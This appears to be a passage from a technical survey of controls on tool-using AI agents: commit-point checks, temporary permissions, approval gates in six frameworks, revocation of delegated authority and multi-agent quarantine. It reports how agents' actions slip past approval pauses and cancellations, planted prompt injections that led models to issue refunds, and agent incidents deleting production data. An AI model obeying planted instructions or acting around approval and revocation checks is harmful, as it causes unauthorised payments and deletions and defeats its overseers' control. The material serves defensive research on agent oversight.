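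Five models then worked on ticket tasks with CommitGate switched on and attempted 131 writes. The service accepted the 62 that had a valid approval and refused the other 69. In matched runs without CommitGate, LangChain carried out all 28 writes whose authority had lapsed while approval was pending, because the models had no turn in which to react. Such delays occur in other agent frameworks too.

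Some refusals came from changes that hardly mattered. The policy tied each approval to the version of the whole ticket, so an edit to a field the agent had never read cancelled the approval. Each of the five models also sent two approved writes in one message at least once. The first write created a new ticket version, so the service refused the second as out of date. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemma and Fable recovered by getting a new approval, but Sonnet stopped after rereading the ticket, and Qwen never completed the second write.

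### What the guarantee depends on

Santos-Grueiro proved in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, that every change made under his rule has a valid bundle behind it. The proof assumes complete mediation and that the check and write happen as one indivisible step. It covers a model of the system, not the Python programs he tested.

The programs that sign the claims must also be trustworthy. If the approval system signed approval 3 together with version 8 of the ticket, the bundle would be valid even though nobody had approved that combination. Another test made the part that looks up current facts report stale evidence as current, and CommitGate passed unauthorised changes in all three systems.

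The policy must list every relevant fact. A policy for running a script, for example, has to include the script's contents, or the rewritten script in OpenClaw would still pass. A policy that lists too much causes needless refusals. In a test with nine harmless changes elsewhere in a service, CommitGate refused all nine writes when the policy covered any change to the service, but none when it covered only the relevant facts.

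*Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) describes a competing system that also checks state at the commit point and has the same limit. It preserved all 700 harmless cases in an outside test suite but let invalid actions through in 25% of the attacks, because those actions broke rules that the system did not represent. The paper also reports tests of a rebuilt earlier version of CommitGate, which made invalid changes in about 45% of cases. Santos-Grueiro responds that the rebuilt version used a different policy and a different final check, so the figure doesn't measure his program. The figure does show how much the program's results depend on the policy someone writes for it.

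### Services that offer no such check

The wholesaler could add these checks to its database or release service, but usually not to a third-party accounting service, which has no access to approvals recorded in the wholesaler's system. A broker can check the approval immediately before sending a request, but *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that this check alone cannot resolve a race with a service that doesn't cooperate. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) explains that revoking the agent's credential after the request has been sent may prevent a second attempt, but doesn't cancel the first or reveal whether the service completed it.

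Conditional writes can still protect some of the facts behind an approval. *OpenPort Protocol* (2026) applies them to risky writes that wait for a person's approval. The software records a fingerprint of the relevant state when it prepares the write and compares it with the current state before execution. If they differ, for example because someone else has edited an invoice, the software refuses the write and the agent has to seek a new approval.

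*AID-Guard* (Tong, Dai and Guo, 2026) describes what a broker can guarantee with different services. The system records a request in its own database just before sending it. If the user revokes the approval before that record exists, AID-Guard sends nothing. A later revocation prevents further requests but cannot recall the one already sent.

If a reply is lost, the wholesaler may not know whether a refund went through. Some services let a client label a request so that repeating it has no further effect. If the service keeps the result under that label, AID-Guard can look it up or safely repeat the request. Otherwise, AID-Guard treats the outcome as uncertain and never retries automatically. This avoids paying the customer twice, but someone has to find out whether the refund went through.

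Stripe lets its users cancel a payment, while many services offer no way to cancel an action. In 30 trials in Stripe's test mode, Tong and colleagues sent a confirmation and a cancellation for the same payment at overlapping times. The cancellation took effect every time, and no payment went through. Thirty trials could easily miss a failure that happens a few times in a hundred.

Even so, a last-minute check by a broker is worthwhile. Hours may pass between an approval and the agent's action, but usually only a fraction of a second passes between the broker's check and the service's write. People rarely revoke an approval in that short interval. An attacker who controls the timing could aim for it, so irreversible actions such as large payments should go through a service that can check and write in one step. Most of the 17 flaws could also occur without any change in timing, and a broker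 can prevent many such failures without the service's help by comparing the exact request with the approval.

### Permissions that outlast a subtask

A permission can also outlast the reason for it. An agent may need a file for a few minutes but keep access to it for the rest of the task. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) presents Portico, a program that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws temporary permissions when the reason for them ends.

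In his main example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to two files, `src/api.py` and `src/serialization.py`. It starts with access to the first file, that file's test and the command that runs the test. When it asks for the second file, Portico confirms that the task's written contract allows the access and gives the agent temporary handles for reading and editing. Once the tests pass, Portico cancels the handles. The agent may still remember the file's name, but it cannot open the file without a new grant.

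Portico determines when a subtask ends from events that the model cannot fake, such as the result of a test that Portico itself ran. It ignores any claim by the model that it has finished or needs more time.

Santos-Grueiro compared Portico with a version that granted the same permissions at the same times but never withdrew them. Both completed all ten runs. When the agent later tried to read a file it no longer needed, Portico refused all ten attempts and the other version allowed all ten. In six scripted cases with a forbidden write, Portico blocked every write and the other version carried out every one. These results follow almost directly from the two designs, so the tests mainly confirm that Portico works as intended. They don't measure how often agents misuse old permissions.

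Agents completed fewer tasks with Portico. Across 185 runs of ordinary coding tasks, they completed 161 with Portico and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools and files. They stayed within the task in every Portico run, compared with 92% of runs with the fixed list. In 42 further runs on real software projects, agents completed 31 with Portico and all 42 when they kept their permissions. Some contracts ended access too early or offered no way to renew it, and some models failed to ask for it again. The study did not measure how long it takes to write a contract.

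Portico also needs to check the handle again immediately before each write. His tests handled one request at a time, but if an agent sends several at once, Portico could approve an edit just before a test passes and the permission ends, and the edit could take effect afterwards.

At PocketOS, a contract for the staging task would probably have kept Cursor's agent from opening the unrelated file that held the Railway token. Such a contract works only if every file read and network request goes through Portico.

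## Approval, cancel and timeout controls tested in six agent frameworks

An agent can run several actions at once, and an approval gate may pause only one of them. For example, the wholesaler's agent might ask the clerk to approve the change to invoice 1047 while another part of the same run emails the customer about it. By the time the clerk rejects the change, the email has already gone out.

A July 2026 study, revised in August, tested whether six agent frameworks prevent such failures. Five were Python frameworks: LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. The sixth was LangGraph.js, the JavaScript version of LangGraph. All six failed at least one test.

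### Four promises and how the study tested them

Someone who pauses an agent, cancels its run or sets a time limit would reasonably expect four things:

- While the agent waits for approval, nothing with an outside effect happens.
- A rejected action never happens.
- When the agent resumes, it does not repeat work it has already done.
- Once the software reports that a run has been cancelled or has timed out, that run has no further effects.

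For each promise, the author wrote small programs that don't use a language model. One program runs a workflow with an approval gate on one branch and an action on another, and records whether the action happens before the approval request is answered. Where a framework relies on a model to choose actions, a fixed script replaces the model.

Such a program does the same thing every time, so a failure cannot be due to an unlucky response from a model. The author got the same results in at least three computing environments. A single failure is enough to show that a framework allows a fault. The tests do not measure how often the fault occurs in practice, because the author wrote the plan that triggers it.

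### How an action gets past an approval gate

LangGraph runs a workflow in steps. Branches that are ready at the same time run together in one step, and the next step starts only when they have all finished. When one branch reaches an approval gate, LangGraph stops that branch but lets the others finish the step. It then starts no further steps until a person answers.

| Moment | Branch that edits the invoice | Branch that emails the customer |
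|---|---|---|
| The step begins | Starts | Starts |
| A few milliseconds later | Reaches the approval gate and stops | Sends the email |
| The step ends and the clerk gets the request | Waits | Has finished |
| The clerk rejects the change | Never edits the invoice | Has nothing left to stop |

The clerk could not have prevented the email by answering faster, because the action finishes before LangGraph returns control to the program that would pass on her answer. The author tried delays from zero to two seconds, and the parallel action happened during the pause in all 20 runs at each setting. He also ran a version with a real web request, which reached its destination about half a second before the scripted rejection.

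To find out which actions run while approval is pending, he generated 1,000 random workflows, each with one approval gate. LangGraph ran all 577 actions that shared a step with the gate. It ran none of the 331 actions due in later steps on parallel branches, and none of the 363 that came after the gate on its own branch. An approval directly before the invoice edit therefore blocks the edit. The risk is that the clerk may assume the pause also covers actions in the same step as the gate.

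An independent test on LangChain's forum gave the same result. In the thread *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, MSJavaScript asked how to pause one part of a run while the rest continued. Another user tested this on LangGraph 1.2.9 with two branches. The step scheduled alongside the pause ran, but the step after it waited until the run resumed.

LlamaIndex organises parallel work with events, Microsoft's framework passes messages between components, and OpenAI's runs several tool calls from a single model response, but all three let the parallel action run. CrewAI has no approval gate, because its human input feature asks for feedback after the tool has run.

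### Actions that land after a cancel or timeout

Cancelling a run often only makes the calling program stop waiting for the result. Whether the tool also stops depends on how it runs. An asynchronous Python tool returns control to a scheduler whenever it waits, for example for a server's reply, and the scheduler can end it at that point. A tool that blocks while it waits usually runs on a separate thread, which Python cannot safely stop from outside. The framework reports that it has cancelled the run, but the thread continues, and a tool that was sending an email may still send it several seconds later.

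JavaScript has a similar problem even with asynchronous tools. These tools return promises, objects that represent unfinished work, and other code cannot interrupt a promise. LangGraph.js reported to the program that its cancel request had succeeded, but the action still happened afterwards.

Some frameworks outside the study document this behaviour. According to PraisonAI's *async tool safety*, when a tool running on a thread exceeds its time limit, the software returns an error and abandons the thread. An agent that reads the error might reasonably try again, and the customer could then get two emails.

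Stopping a tool or revoking an approval does not recall a remote request already sent or work already handed to other agents, and no framework can remove this limit. The study's tests mostly used harmless local actions, so passing the cancellation test shows only that a framework can stop a tool before it acts.

Stopping a tool immediately can also be the wrong choice. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes a framework that makes the developer choose whether to cancel at once, after the model's current response, or after the running tool calls finish. The last option suits a tool that would leave records half changed if interrupted. When CxyZyr asked about stopping a LangGraph run at any moment, in *How can I implement the ability to interrupt and resume execution*, another user knew of no official way to force a stop. That user also warned that cancelling in the middle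 of a step risks losing the work in progress, because LangGraph saves its state only between steps.

### Results by framework

The table omits rejected actions because their results follow from the first column. If the parallel action happened during the pause, a rejection comes too late to prevent it.

| Framework | Holds parallel actions during an approval pause? | Avoids repeating work on resume? | Prevents actions after a cancel? | Prevents actions after a timeout? |
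|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | No | No | Only with asynchronous tools | No |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Yes | Not with tools on threads | Yes |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Yes | Only with asynchronous tools | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Yes | Only with asynchronous tools | Yes |
| CrewAI | Has no gate before the action | Not tested | Not with tools on threads | Reports the timeout only after the action |
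| LangGraph.js | No | No | No | No |

OpenAI's toolkit handles timeouts particularly well because it rejects a time limit on any tool it cannot interrupt. The developer therefore discovers the problem while building the agent rather than after the agent has sent an unwanted email. CrewAI waits for the late tool to finish before reporting the timeout, so its report is accurate, but the time limit doesn't stop the tool.

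The timeout failures of LangGraph and Microsoft's framework deserve less weight because the tested versions had no time limit for a whole run. The author added one in the surrounding program, as a developer would have to.

LlamaIndex, Microsoft's framework and OpenAI's save the results of finished work so they don't have to repeat it. LangGraph restarts the interrupted part of the workflow from its beginning. *Resume Means Resume* (2026) examines this hazard separately.

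The author also tested Temporal, a system for long-running workflows that engineers often suggest as a remedy. Temporal records finished work and did not repeat it in the tests, but a parallel action still ran while the workflow was paused for approval. Its tools receive a cancellation only if they regularly report that they are still running. One tool stopped in time when it sent these reports but acted after the cancellation when it didn't. The author does not count these results as broken promises, because Temporal's documentation explains the reporting requirement and never implies that waiting for approval on one branch stops the others.

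### How often models trigger the fault

The author tested how often models produce a plan that could get past a gate by giving five models ten tasks, 100 times each. Every task offered one consequential tool, such as a refund, and two harmless read-only tools. He counted how often a model requested the consequential action together with a harmless one, because a framework would then run them in parallel.

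GPT-4o, a model from 2024, did this in 14% of the runs in which it used the consequential tool, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it in 4%. The rates varied widely by task, reaching 75% for GPT-4o on a clean-up task and 34% for Claude on a transfer.

The other three models, from Google, DeepSeek and Meta, almost never combined the calls, but this was not a sign of caution. When the author removed the consequential tool, they still never requested the two harmless tools together in 90 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15. He had reached the three models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. When he tried other routes, Meta's Llama 3.3 combined the calls in 8% of runs, a newer Gemini model did so in 2%, and a newer DeepSeek model never did.

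Next, he connected four models to LangGraph and ran the three tasks most likely to cause trouble. A consequential action went ahead during the approval pause in 215 of 1,200 runs.

| Model | Runs with an action during the pause, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Every combined request led to an action during the pause because the author put the pause on one branch and the consequential action on the other. If a developer had put the approval directly in front of a refund, LangGraph would have held the refund and let only the harmless lookup through. The 215 runs therefore measure how often these models make parallel requests on three selected tasks, not how often an approval placed directly in front of an action would fail.

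The problem mostly did not arise in ordinary tasks. On τ-bench, the customer-service benchmark, GPT-4o and Claude tended to gather information in parallel and then act one step at a time. In the 71 turns that included a consequential action, neither model also requested a harmless lookup. GPT-4o requested two or more consequential actions together in 9 of its 52 such turns, but Claude never did.

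Requesting two consequential actions at once is the more worrying case, because an approval for one may not cover the other. The author wrote five tasks that each needed two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team. GPT-4o requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks with several actions are also common. In τ-bench, 39% of retail tasks and 30% of airline tasks require at least two changes to the records. But the 500 runs used only one rather old model, and a newer one might behave differently.

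An attacker can make the parallel plan much more likely. The author planted an instruction to issue a refund in a support ticket and ran each of four models on it 100 times. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside lookups in 95 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In the same two-branch arrangement as before, all 121 refunds went through during the pause.

The author also searched the frameworks' public issue trackers and found 13 incidents of the kinds he had tested. Six involved repeated work, five involved pauses on parallel branches, and two involved runs that continued after a cancellation. In one of these two, a LlamaIndex user reported that part of a workflow ran to completion after the run was cancelled or timed out.

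The five reports about parallel pauses concern how the software handles several pauses at once. None describes an action that happened while someone was deciding. The author suggests that people might not notice such an action, or might blame the tool for it. That is possible, but the parallel fault still has no confirmed case outside the author's own tests, whereas users have reported both repeated work and late actions.

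### SoundGate

If branches run in parallel and an approval gate pauses only its own branch, a framework can handle actions in the other branches in three ways. It can hold them all until the person answers, which loses the speed of working in parallel. It can let them through. Or it can require a checking program to approve each action before it takes effect.

The author built such a checking program, SoundGate, which runs outside the framework. Framework developers could build the same check into their own products, but a separate program works with several frameworks and doesn't depend on their developers for fixes.

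Before a tool does anything with an outside effect, it sends SoundGate the run's identifier, a key that names the action, and a statement of whether the action needs approval. SoundGate then applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action in this run, refuse it as a duplicate.
3. If a person has rejected the action, refuse.
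4. If the action needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The tool acts only after a release. A thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks its request to send the email. If SoundGate is unavailable, the tool must not act.

The second rule depends on well-chosen keys. A key such as "email corrected invoice 1047" stays the same if the agent repeats the step, so SoundGate recognises the duplicate. If the software generates a new key for every attempt, SoundGate will release the email twice. If two different emails share a key, SoundGate will refuse the second.

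SoundGate holds individual actions rather than the whole run. If the wholesaler marks only the invoice edit as needing approval, SoundGate will release the email immediately, as LangGraph would, so somebody has to mark the email too. A developer could probably get similar protection in LangGraph by requiring approval for the email, since LangGraph held every action placed behind a gate. SoundGate protects better against late and repeated actions, which an extra approval would not stop.

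### SoundGate's results and cost

SoundGate blocked every fault the author had found in the six frameworks, provided the action was routed through it. When he repeated the 1,200 live runs with SoundGate in place, no consequential action got through before the scripted operator rejected it. None of the planted refunds got through either.

He then checked whether SoundGate interfered with legitimate work by running GPT-4o on 20 τ-bench retail tasks with and without it. A program approved every change immediately. SoundGate released all 20 changes and typically added 1.1 milliseconds to each, in tasks that took about 38 seconds. Scores differed on eight tasks, and three of those scores were higher with SoundGate. The author attributes the differences to randomness in the models. This is plausible because SoundGate refused nothing, but 20 tasks are too few to rule out a small effect.

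SoundGate can also save each decision to disk before replying, so it still recognises duplicates and cancelled runs after a crash. In a separate speed test, this raised the typical delay to between 7 and 11 milliseconds. With 128 programs sending requests at once, SoundGate handled about 12,000 a second.

The author proved the rules correct for a mathematical model of SoundGate, and compared that model with the real program over 12 million random operations without finding a difference. Earlier testing had exposed a serious bug. A tool could resubmit an action that was waiting for approval and mark it as not needing approval. SoundGate would release the action, then release it again when the person approved the original request. The author fixed this, but SoundGate still relies on the tool to mark correctly, the first time, whether an action needs approval, so an agent that writes its own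 tools should not control that marking.

### What SoundGate needs from the rest of the system

SoundGate works only if every action with an outside effect passes through it. Connecting a tool takes a standard wrapper of 22 lines in Python or 42 in JavaScript, but the developer has to find every tool that needs one, and any tool they miss runs without SoundGate's checks. An agent that can run its own commands, like the Cursor agent at PocketOS, could also bypass the wrappers by sending a request directly.

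The author's strongest remedy uses Linux to stop the tools from contacting anything except SoundGate. If a developer forgets a wrapper, the tool's request fails with a visible error and the action does not happen. He tested this with all five Python frameworks. Network restrictions don't cover files or memory shared with other programs, so he closed those routes with further Linux restrictions in separate tests.

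SoundGate approves actions, but the tool has to perform them. If these restrictions let the tool contact only SoundGate, it cannot send an approved email. A working system would need another program, outside the restrictions, to carry out approved actions. A broker that forwards requests, such as Cloudflare's, could do this and also apply SoundGate's rules.

Like AID-Guard, SoundGate also cannot take back an action after releasing it.

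### Whether the frameworks promised any of this

Framework developers could reply that they never formally promised these guarantees. LangChain describes LangGraph's interrupts as a way to "pause graph execution" and warns that code before the pause will run again on resume. Its guide does not cover actions on parallel branches during the pause. In *人机协作*, a Chinese-language guide to the JavaScript version of its toolkit, OpenAI says the toolkit pauses the run when a tool call needs approval. The interrupt rules for Strands Agents, a framework outside the study, are more explicit: "All tools running concurrently will execute".

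The author describes a mismatch between how the controls behave and what their names and documentation imply. He does not accuse anyone of breaking a written guarantee, and he leaves it to the developers to decide which cases are bugs. He argues that someone who requires approval for a refund means that the refund must wait, and isn't thinking about how the software schedules its branches. He points out that the frameworks fail in different places, so at least some of the faults are avoidable.

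His argument is strongest for cancellations. A program misleads users if it reports a run as cancelled while one of its tools is still about to send an email, whatever the documentation says. The refund example is weaker because LangGraph holds a refund when the approval comes directly before it, although it doesn't stop everything else in the same step.

People do seem to expect an interrupt to stop the whole run, though. In the forum thread that MSJavaScript started, the first detailed answer said that an interrupt pauses the whole run and that the rest cannot continue. That is true of later steps, but a later test in the thread showed that actions already scheduled alongside the pause can still run. LangChain could prevent the misunderstanding by adding a sentence like the one in Strands' documentation. Developers who use LangGraph can already avoid the fault by sending the customer's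 email in a step that starts only after the clerk approves the change.

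## Revoking authority that has spread to other tasks and agents

An agent framework may report a run as cancelled while one of its tools is still working. The wholesaler has even less control over work that its agent has already handed to another service or agent. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) shows that such work can still take effect after someone has ended the agent's process and revoked its token.

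### A refund that outlives the shutdown

Suppose the customer has already paid for all twelve chairs, and the clerk asks the agent to refund two. The agent has the payment service set the money aside. It then puts a message in a queue, a list of jobs that a worker program on another machine carries out one by one. The clerk learns that a colleague has already paid the refund, and she shuts the agent down. The agent's software acknowledges the cancellation, the authorization server revokes the token, and the process exits. But the message is still in the queue, and a minute later the worker reads it and completes the refund, so the customer gets the money twice.

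Zhu and Wang's counterexample also includes a reservation at an outside service, a queued message, and three confirmations that the task has stopped. The confirmations are all true, but none of them covers the queue.

| Observation | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A service acknowledges the cancellation | The service accepted the request or tried to act on it | Whether work already under way, or passed on, can still take effect |
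| The process exits | One program has ended | Queued messages, scheduled jobs, remote tasks and credentials it created |
| The authorization server revokes the token | The server no longer treats that token as valid | Tokens derived from it, services relying on an earlier check, and requests already accepted |
| One service reports no unfinished work | That service has nothing left to do at that moment | Messages on their way to it from elsewhere |

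In MCP's extension for long-running tasks and in Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol that lets agents send each other work, a cancellation is only a request that the receiving side tries to honour. Zhu and Wang consider this reasonable because a remote service may already have done something it cannot undo.

Revoking everything that descends from the agent's permission would stop the refund. If the worker also pays refunds for the sales department, which gave it a separate permission, revocation could stop those refunds too. *VERA* (2026) addresses this by removing a single link in a chain of delegation and keeping any agent that has another valid source of permission. The wholesaler would still have to find the refund already in the queue and make sure the worker doesn't pay it under the sales department's permission.

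### Retiring a permission in steps

Zhu and Wang call the permission at the top of such a chain a root. In the example, the root is the clerk's grant for the refund task. Their protocol shuts it down in five steps:

1. **Retire the root.** A central ledger marks the clerk's grant as ended and refuses to issue, renew or widen any permission based on it. The ledger also fixes a list of the services that could still act on the grant and the messages already sent under it.
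2. **Block it at each service.** Every service on the list installs a rule that refuses new actions based on the retired grant.
3. **Account for unfinished work.** Each task, scheduled job and reservation must have ended, run into a block, taken effect before the block, or moved to another valid permission.
4. **Account for messages in transit.** Each message on the list must have been accepted by a known service, refused, or expired.
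5. **Report the result.** The answer is "stopped", "not stopped" or "unknown".

The ledger cannot make a distant service refuse anything, so the protocol also needs a block at each service. The payment service may accept the refund after the ledger entry is made but before the block is installed. The protocol doesn't reverse such a refund, but it requires a receipt showing that the service accepted it before installing the block. A verdict of "stopped" therefore means that nothing more can happen under the clerk's grant, though the wholesaler may still find a refund dated a second after the clerk's decision.

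Messages need a separate step because two services can both correctly report that they have no work left while a message is travelling between them. The payment service might report just before the message arrives, and the queue just after sending it. Zhu and Wang give every message a unique identifier and match each one separately, because one lost message and one duplicate would cancel out if only the totals sent and received were compared.

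A worker with several permissions can sometimes keep working after one of them, such as the clerk's, is revoked. If either the clerk or the sales manager could authorise a refund alone, the worker may continue under the manager's permission. This requires a fresh check, and the manager's permission must cover exactly the same remaining action. If the refund needs both permissions, the worker cannot continue with it. The sales department's own refunds continue because they never depended on the clerk.

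The final report gives known problems priority over missing information. If a refund is still pending, the status is "not stopped", even when another service has failed to reply. If nobody has found a pending action but some evidence is missing, the status is "unknown". Neither status changes to "stopped" just because time has passed.

### Tests of the protocol

Zhu and Wang ran 17 scripted cases in a local program that contacted no real services, and all of them ended as expected. In the most informative cases, a worker had scheduled an action before the shutdown began.

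| What the shutdown did | Late actions accepted |
|---|---|
| Cancelled the task | 2 of 2 |
| Retired the root but installed no block | 1 of 1 |
| Retired the root and installed the block | 0 of 2 |
| Did both, then restarted the ledger | 0 of 1 |
| Did both, while another program held an outdated copy of the ledger | 0 of 1 |

The scheduled action was the same in each case, so the difference must come from the block at the service. A separately written checking program agreed with all 17 results and rejected 44 records that Zhu and Wang had altered, for example by moving a message to after the shutdown and recalculating the fingerprints that would have exposed the change.

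Zhu and Wang wrote both the test cases and the expected results, so the tests show that their program follows their design but not how often real services leave work behind. A mathematical proof covers the general design under nine assumptions, including that the list of services is complete and that every action passes through a service that enforces the block. Both of these assumptions would be false if an agent had found an unlisted way to make payments.

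### Services that expose no status

Zhu and Wang argue that if a payment company offers no way to list pending refunds, block them, or find out when they can no longer happen, nobody can certify that the agent's work there has stopped.

The company may have no refund pending, or it may have a delayed refund waiting to go out. Everything the wholesaler can observe is identical in both cases, so any checking program must give the same answer in both, or the same odds of each answer if it involves chance. A program that can answer "stopped" will therefore sometimes be wrong when a refund is waiting. The only safe answer is "unknown", even though a program that always gives it will fail to recognise when everything really has ended.

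The missing information exists only inside the payment company, so more time or a better program would not help. A final receipt, a block, or a guaranteed limit on how long a refund can stay pending would help. With a guaranteed limit, the wholesaler could wait until it had passed.

The argument is sound, so before connecting an agent to a service, the wholesaler can ask whether the service can list or block pending work according to the permission that started it. If it can't, the wholesaler can hold refunds in its own broker until the last moment, so that it is uncertain only about requests the broker has already sent.

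### How long a revoked token keeps working

Few services can install a block for one retired permission, so in practice most shutdowns rely on revoking tokens. How much an agent can still do depends on how quickly each service learns of the revocation. Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple upper limit:

calls after revocation ≤ *v* × *t*,

where *v* is the agent's speed in calls per second and *t* is the time until its token stops working.

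Suppose an agent makes 2 calls a second and its token has 15 minutes left when the clerk revokes it. If services check only the expiry time, the agent can make 2 × 900 = 1,800 more calls. If they check for revocation every 5 seconds, it can make about 2 × 5 = 10, plus any it makes during the delay before the revocation reaches them. A 15-minute delay was tolerable for a clerk editing invoices by hand, but an agent could edit every invoice the wholesaler has in that time.

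Services can learn of a revocation in several ways. They can download a revocation list, which names revoked credentials, but a revoked token keeps working until the next download. They can ask the authorization server about a token's status. Asking at every request removes almost all of the delay but adds a network round trip each time. The authorization server can also notify them. South points to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending such notices in near real time, but calls revocation along chains of delegated tokens "largely unsolved". A user may revoke the first agent's access without any notice reaching the services that accept tokens further down the chain.

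Parakhin compared four methods in a simulation of an agent making 100 calls per time step.

| How the credential ends | Upper limit on calls after revocation | Calls in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| It expires after 60 steps | Speed × remaining lifetime | 6,000 |
| A check every 23 steps finds the revocation | Speed × (time between checks + network delay) | 2,400 |
| A notification arrives after 5 steps | Speed × network delay | 500 |
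| It runs out after 50 uses | Number of uses left | 50 |

The simulated agent worked at a constant speed, so the results match the formulas exactly and add little beyond showing how much the settings matter. With a check at every step instead of every 23 steps, the second method would have allowed about 200 calls.

Parakhin calls the deletion of the SaaStr database by Replit's agent an instance of the same problem, but the example fits poorly. Nobody had revoked that agent's access, so faster revocation would have made no difference.

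### Credentials that need a heartbeat

Revocation lists, status checks and notifications all fail if a service loses contact with the authorization server. The service must then either refuse everyone or risk accepting revoked tokens. *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026) proposes credentials that stop working unless the agent that created them keeps renewing them.

In this design, a parent agent signs a short message called a heartbeat and sends it to its sub-agents every 10 seconds. A sub-agent must include a recent heartbeat whenever it proves its identity to a service. The service checks the parent's signature with a public key it saved earlier and uses its own clock to check that the heartbeat is no more than 30 seconds old. If an operator shuts down the parent, the heartbeats stop and every sub-agent soon loses access, even if no shutdown message reaches the sub-agents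 or the services.

The longest that a sub-agent can keep working is

*W* ≤ *A* + *h* + *ε*,

where *A* is the greatest age the service accepts, *h* is the time between heartbeats and *ε* is the largest error in the clocks. With the recommended settings and accurate clocks, that is 30 + 10 = 40 seconds. An agent making 2 calls a second could make 80 more, far fewer than with expiry alone but more than with a working status check every 5 seconds. Deochake's headline figure, a 90-fold improvement, compares 40 seconds with a one-hour token whose status nobody checks.

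Deochake tested the design with five GPT-4o-mini agents in a sandbox. After he killed their parent, agents with ordinary tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds he recorded. At that rate, they could have made about 14,000 before their one-hour tokens expired. Agents that needed heartbeats made 48 calls in 12 seconds and none after that. These tests used shorter settings, with a limit of 20 seconds. In another test, an injected instruction told an agent to ignore authentication errors and continue. The agent tried, but all ten calls it made after its last heartbeat became too old failed.

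The design moves some of the risk from the network to the clocks. If a service's clock is 30 seconds slow, sub-agents can keep working for 70 seconds after the shutdown. If its clock is fast, the service refuses agents that should have access. Lost heartbeats also lock out legitimate agents, though rarely. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of requests. A parent that loses its connection for a minute would lock out all its sub-agents.

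A thief who steals the parent's signing key can produce new heartbeats indefinitely. The operator has to tell every service to stop trusting that key, which again requires the network. Deochake recommends keeping the key in protected hardware and suggests giving the tokens a long lifetime, such as 24 hours, since the heartbeats control when access ends. The long lifetime seems unwise, because any service that failed to check the heartbeat would accept the token for a whole day.

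Stopping an agent's heartbeats also does not cancel work that a service has already accepted. In the refund example, the agent needed a valid credential to put the message in the queue. If the worker pays the refund using its own credential, stopping the agent's heartbeats does not stop the payment.

### Limits on the number of uses

A credential can also expire after a fixed number of calls. With a limit of 50, a revoked agent can make at most 50 more calls before it needs a new credential, which the authorization server will refuse to issue. The agent's speed and the state of the network don't affect this limit. South recommends such limits because timely revocation is hard to guarantee.

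A smaller use limit gives more protection but requires more renewals. In Parakhin's simulation, 2% of calls needed a renewal with a limit of 50, and 10% with a limit of 10. Use limits are also much less helpful for slow agents. In a simulated bank whose agents made at most one call per time step, a limit of 60 uses allowed an average of 32 unauthorised calls, compared with 30 under ordinary expiry and 15 with notifications.

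The limit also has to cover all the agents that share a task. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* gives the example of a task that may buy one item but uses two agents, each allowed to buy one. Together they buy two items without either exceeding its own limit. To prevent this, the broker or service needs a shared count of purchases, which should include any whose outcome is still unknown.

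A use limit doesn't restrict how harmful each call can be. Parakhin acknowledges that an attacker who controls an agent could use the remaining calls for the most damaging actions. At PocketOS, a single request deleted the production volume, so a limit of 50 calls would not have helped. Use limits suit work in which harm builds up with each call, such as copying customer records. Even then, revocation cannot take back the records an agent has already read.

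### Stopping part of a group of agents

An operator who shuts down every agent also loses the work of those that were behaving properly. To stop just one agent, the operator needs that agent to have its own credential, because revoking a shared token would stop every agent that uses it.

*Optional Traps* (2026) describes a test in which each agent had its own signed identity. Researchers planted a fake key, like the canaries that Hartman suggests, and revoked access for any agent that used it. Three attacking agents lost access the first time they tried the key. The system refused their 58 later requests while the other agents kept working. But in another round, a legitimate agent also lost access because it took the planted key, even though its prompt contained the correct one.

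Removing the agent at fault may still not be enough, because other agents may have acted on its output. If one of the wholesaler's agents misreads a delivery note, a second may use the wrong figures to change the invoice, and a third may order replacement chairs. All three have valid credentials and stay within their permissions. Revoking the first agent's token would not stop the order.

*AIRLOCK* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that stops only the work that bad output has reached. A program on each machine handles every message between agents and every outside action, and records what each agent has read. When an alert identifies a faulty output, Airlock looks up which agents read it, then which agents read their output, and so on. Full quarantine then pauses all the affected work and blocks its outside actions. Alternatively, a selective cut looks for the least disruptive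 set of restrictions that keeps the affected work away from protected actions. This might leave an agent running but withdraw its permission to switch on a lamp.

### The smart-home comparison

Zhan and colleagues compared these approaches in a smart-home service with three agents. A planner wrote a device schedule containing an error. An assistant read the schedule, answered questions and sometimes operated a desk lamp. An automation agent controlled two other devices and never read the schedule. The alert came either before the assistant read the schedule or 15 seconds after it started work. The table gives averages over five runs, with the early alert first and the late alert second.

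| Response to the alert | Harmful lamp commands | Correct answers | Automation commands kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 / 13 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block the faulty schedule | 0 / 13 | 45 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Cut the planner's links to other agents | 17 / 11 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Stop the planner's whole team | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
| Block all devices | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Airlock, full quarantine | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |
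| Airlock, selective cut | 0 / 0 | 9 / 0 | 13 / 10 |

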